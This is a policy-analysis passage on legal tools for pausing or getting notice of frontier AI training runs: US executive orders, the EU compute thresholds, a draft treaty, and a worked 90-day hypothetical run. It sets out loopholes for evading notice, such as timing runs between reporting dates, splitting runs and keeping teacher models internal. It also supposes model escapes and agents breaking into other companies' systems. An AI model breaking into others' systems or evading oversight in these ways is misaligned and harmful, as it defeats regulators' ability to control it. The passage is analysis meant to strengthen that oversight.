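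### The executive order and the accord

The Trump administration has relied on cooperation instead of new legal duties. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether models "under development" had advanced cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified.

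A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. If the developer planned no such release, the 30 days would have no date to count back from. The order also bars using this section to create a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses. Officials might learn that a model was dangerous months before the public did, but the order gives them no power to stop its training.

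Export controls are a stronger federal tool. An order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos in June could in principle deny many researchers access to an unreleased model they are working on. Their American colleagues could still train and use the model, though a company might halt the work anyway if it could not separate the two groups.

In September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main provisions. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and to ensure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee would check whether the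 controls work.

The accord therefore covers training more clearly than the Kill Switch Act does. But its provisions cover fixing problems without mentioning a pause during the repair, so a company could keep a run going while engineers work. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start."

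Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who would serve on it, and such a board could not order a halt without legal authority to do so.

California's SB 53 could give parts of the accord some legal force. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate industry best practices into their frameworks. If the companies agreed on a rule for pausing after an escape and wrote it into those frameworks, California could penalize a company that broke it.

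### A power to block training and internal use

Amodei wants Congress to go much further. In the passage Lifland quotes, he proposes that companies assess a new frontier model's risks each time they begin training it or using it internally. The government could block either step, or the model's release, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable." Unlike the Kill Switch Act, his proposal would let officials act before an incident and clearly cover pretraining.

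The difficulty is deciding what risk is unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Lifland replies that contested judgments seem unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature, though he still supports the power. A good process can require officials to publish their reasons, hear the company's side and treat competitors alike, but it cannot establish how likely a half-trained model is to escape.

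Congress could limit the problem by requiring stronger evidence for longer halts. A break-in or a monitoring failure could justify a pause of a few days without a forecast. To block a run for months, officials would have to show that the danger remained and that less disruptive safeguards would not be enough. A court could also review an order based on a break-in more easily than one based on a prediction, because judges could examine what the model had done.

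## Advance notice of planned training runs

Officials can't stop a training run they don't know about, and they may first hear of a model when it is finished. A notification duty would require developers to report large runs before they start or soon afterward. It would not by itself let anyone block a run, but it would give officials time to use whatever legal powers they have.

### What a useful notice contains

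Suppose Northlake plans to pretrain Heron's successor on 50,000 rented H100s. To be ready to halt the run, officials would need to know:

- how much computing Northlake expects to use;
- where the chips are and who owns them, since officials might have to order the cloud host to end the job;
- when the run will start and finish;
- what safeguards Northlake plans, including who can open the weights and who can pause the run at night;
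- when Northlake will stop to evaluate the model.

The evaluation points matter because a training run is easiest to halt then. The company has a fresh checkpoint and new test results, which officials can compare with its predictions.

Northlake can estimate the computing in advance with a formula from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

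*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the top speed of one chip, and *U* the share of that speed the run achieves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If Northlake uses 50,000 H100s for 90 days at 39 percent of top speed, the run takes about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a steady rate, it passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 60.

The EU guidelines call for little more than this number, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company calculated it. The Commission would learn that Northlake was planning a very large run, but not necessarily where or when.

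MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require far more. Developers would have to hand over all their training code and give inspectors supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. During the run, an international body could request checkpoints and order a pause if it saw worrying behavior.

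### The American rule that never took effect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their work on powerful models, including planned training runs. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the information partly to find out whether the models could withstand cyberattacks. It sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September.

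The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Reports would have been due on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. The bureau would then have asked about the security of the training process, ownership of the weights and the results of safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

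The proposed rule was still not final in November 2024, when AGORA (2024) archived it, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. That law remains in force, so a future administration could probably revive the rule without new legislation.

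### The EU's two-week deadline

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the company learns that it will. Companies usually learn this early because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, training takes considerable planning and developers set aside the computing power in advance.

The guidelines therefore tell companies to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the company must track its compute and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. Companies must count the compute they use to generate private training data, including data they discard, but can leave out evaluations and exploratory experiments.

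An estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. A company whose run will actually take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could estimate 9.3 × 10²⁴ in good faith and start without telling anyone. It would have to notify the Commission once it realized that the run would cross the threshold.

The dispute over internal models also affects this duty. A company could argue that it owes no notice for a model it never intends to sell, because the guidelines refer to companies training models "with a view to" placing them on the market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the Commission discovers a model that a company should have reported, it can classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

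### Amodei's risk assessments

In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes risk assessments due whenever training or internal use begins, which would cover models that a company does not release. Officials could learn much more from an assessment than from an estimate of computing power. For the assessment to work as advance notice, companies would have to send it to the government early enough for officials to read it and object before training starts.

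Such a law also has to define which companies it covers. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that had no customers but used its models for its own research.

Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually work better, because dangerous models may take less computing power to train in the future. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also objected to the American rule's computing thresholds. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A duty to give notice before a run therefore needs a measure the company can calculate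 in advance, even a crude one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators keep such a threshold up to date by lowering it whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less computing.

### A 90-day run

Northlake starts its run on October 1 and finishes on December 29. It passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 60, November 29. The table uses 10²⁶ FLOP as the notification threshold for every scheme, so that it compares only the timing.

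| Scheme | Latest date for the notice | Days of training left |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US rule, if Northlake planned the run by July 15 | July 15 | 90 |
| Proposed US rule, if Northlake planned it later | October 15 (day 15) | 75 |
| EU, if Northlake makes its estimate on September 1 | September 15 | 90 |
| EU, if Northlake makes its estimate on September 30 | October 14 (day 14) | 76 |
| EU, if Northlake realizes only when it passes the threshold | December 13 (day 74) | 16 |
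| Amodei's proposal, if Northlake must submit its assessment | October 1 (day 1) | 90 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Before October 1, and the run must wait for approval | 90 |

By December 13, Northlake would have used 82 percent of the run's computing. Halting the run then would leave Northlake with a checkpoint not much weaker than the finished base model, so officials would also have to consider a freeze.

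An early notice under the US rule would have been much more useful than a late one. If the bureau had sent its questions on July 15, the answers would have been due on August 14, seven weeks before the run began. If Northlake had first reported the run on October 15, the answers could have arrived as late as November 14, when the run was half over.

Fixed reporting dates also allow a run to start and finish between reports. If Northlake decided on a 90-day run and started it on October 16, the run would finish on January 13, two days before the next report was due. Companies usually plan runs of this size further ahead, but a company that wanted to avoid giving early notice could time its decision this way.

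The same run would reach the EU's actual threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 6. Notice would then be due by October 20, with at least 70 days of training left. A lower threshold therefore gives officials more time to deal with the largest runs, although they also receive more notices about smaller ones. MIRI's actual thresholds would prohibit Northlake's run.

Setting the deadline relative to the start of the run would avoid most of these problems. For example, a company might have to report a run 30 days before it begins and update the notice if its plans change. Officials would then have at least 30 days' notice, no matter when the company decided to do the run. Restarts after hardware failures could be exempt.

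Officials can't tell from a notice of pretraining when staff start using the model. If Northlake gave its engineers a snapshot on November 15, Amodei's proposal is the only scheme in the table that would require another assessment then.

### Finding a run that nobody reported

A company that wants to hide a run can withhold the notice, so officials need other ways to find the run. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider knows how many it uses and for how long. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require sellers of computing power to identify their customers, much as banks do.

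The host could recognize a reportable run without seeing the customer's code. At full speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Northlake's run would exceed 10²⁶ operations at just 27 percent of that speed, which is a modest assumption. The host could report the rental and leave officials to ask Northlake what it was doing.

The proposed US rule would also have required reports on computing clusters, but only those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s at the speed used in Northlake's estimate. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would have been well below this threshold, even though it could complete a reportable run in 60 days. If Northlake had failed to report its run, the cluster reports would not have revealed it.

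A company that owns its chips has no host to report it, but sales records show who bought them. Under MIRI's draft treaty, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 together, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records to look for missing chips. A company could not account for missing chips by saying they had broken, because broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

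Electricity use can reveal a data center that is missing from the register. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 50,000 of them can draw 35 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is hard to hide from a power company. But a data center that serves customers can use as much electricity as one that trains models, so power records are better for finding a secret site than for finding a secret training run at a known one.

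To tell training from inference, officials need to see what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access and later add tamper-resistant monitoring to the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss chips that enforce limits on their own use. One version has a built-in cap on the number of operations. Another works only while its owner keeps renewing a license, so a regulator could stop a run by refusing the renewal. They concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

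Small clusters would remain outside the draft treaty's monitoring, but they are too slow for large runs. Even at full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about 300 years to complete Northlake's run. A company could try to link many small clusters over the internet. The draft prohibits this and would rely partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect it. A country that discovered a run above the limits would have to halt it, and only the international body could let the run resume.

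Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Within one country, embedded evaluators could find unreported runs less intrusively, because under Amodei's September proposal they would examine training pipelines as well as finished models.

### Trade secrets

Companies may object that a notice reveals their plans. A competitor that knew the size and date of Northlake's next run could guess when the model would be released and how capable it might be. Knowing which data center will hold the weights would also help thieves. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the information it wanted to collect as extremely sensitive.

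Both the American and EU schemes protect the confidentiality of what companies report. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from disclosing this information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. The Commission has to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk. A notice could still leak, but a short one contains little that would help a competitor build the model.

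The objection is much stronger against MIRI's demand for all training code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. MIRI's draft would log access and prohibit inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the facility. But inspectors could still remember what they read, and some would work for a rival government. A domestic regulator that only wanted to know when a run would start would not need the code.

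### Split runs and continuous training

A company could also try to stay below a threshold by splitting a training run. Northlake could stop its run on day 45, save a checkpoint and describe the rest as a second run. Each half would take 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the proposed US rule applied to any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, Northlake might have argued that it had nothing to report.

The EU avoids this problem by counting all the computing that goes into a model. The guidelines treat everything the company does after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so saving a checkpoint and starting again would make no difference. A company can still leave out the computing it used to train a larger "teacher" model whose answers it uses to train a smaller one. If it kept the teacher in-house and argued that internal models need no notice, it might not have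 to report either model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to fit into a notification scheme than pretraining. Pretraining on 50,000 chips has a clear start date, but RL may begin with a few experiments and grow gradually as engineers add tasks and restart from different checkpoints. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes training compute as an "initial filter" for risky models and notes that experts disagree about whether to count post-training and inference compute as well. This disagreement matters more now that companies make much of their progress after pretraining.

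Under the EU's broad definition of a model, once Northlake had reported Heron's successor, it would probably not have to notify the Commission again when RL began in January, even if RL took as much computing as pretraining. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that uses learning methods to change a model's weights, which clearly includes RL, and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Northlake's cluster would reach that amount in about nine minutes, so hardly any serious RL on it could stay below that threshold.

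A national law could use a higher threshold and require a new notice each time post-training added a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also require notice when an RL run would give a model internet access for the first time. Neither rule would require identifying the exact day RL began, and the internet rule would cover smaller runs that could still harm outsiders.

### Authorities without enough staff

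Officials also have to be able to respond to the notices they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency, to run mandatory tests on models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the agency had enough staff and tools to test every new frontier model on time.

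An understaffed authority would have the same trouble with training runs. If a company could start unless officials objected within 30 days, many runs would go ahead without serious review. If it had to wait for approval, as in MIRI's draft, a shortage of inspectors would delay safe runs along with dangerous ones. Companies would then have good reason to complain, and perhaps to evade the system.

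The number of notices should be manageable. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and thinks that, with so few, government assessments might be faster than those of a new private industry. A small team could read a few dozen notices a year and pick out the runs that needed a closer look. Judging whether a run's safeguards were adequate would take far more expertise.

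Even a notice that nobody studied in advance could be useful in an emergency. If Northlake's agents broke into another company's systems in November, officials could look up in it which data center to contact, how much longer the run was due to last and who could pause it. Without the notice, they would have to find this out while the agents were still running.
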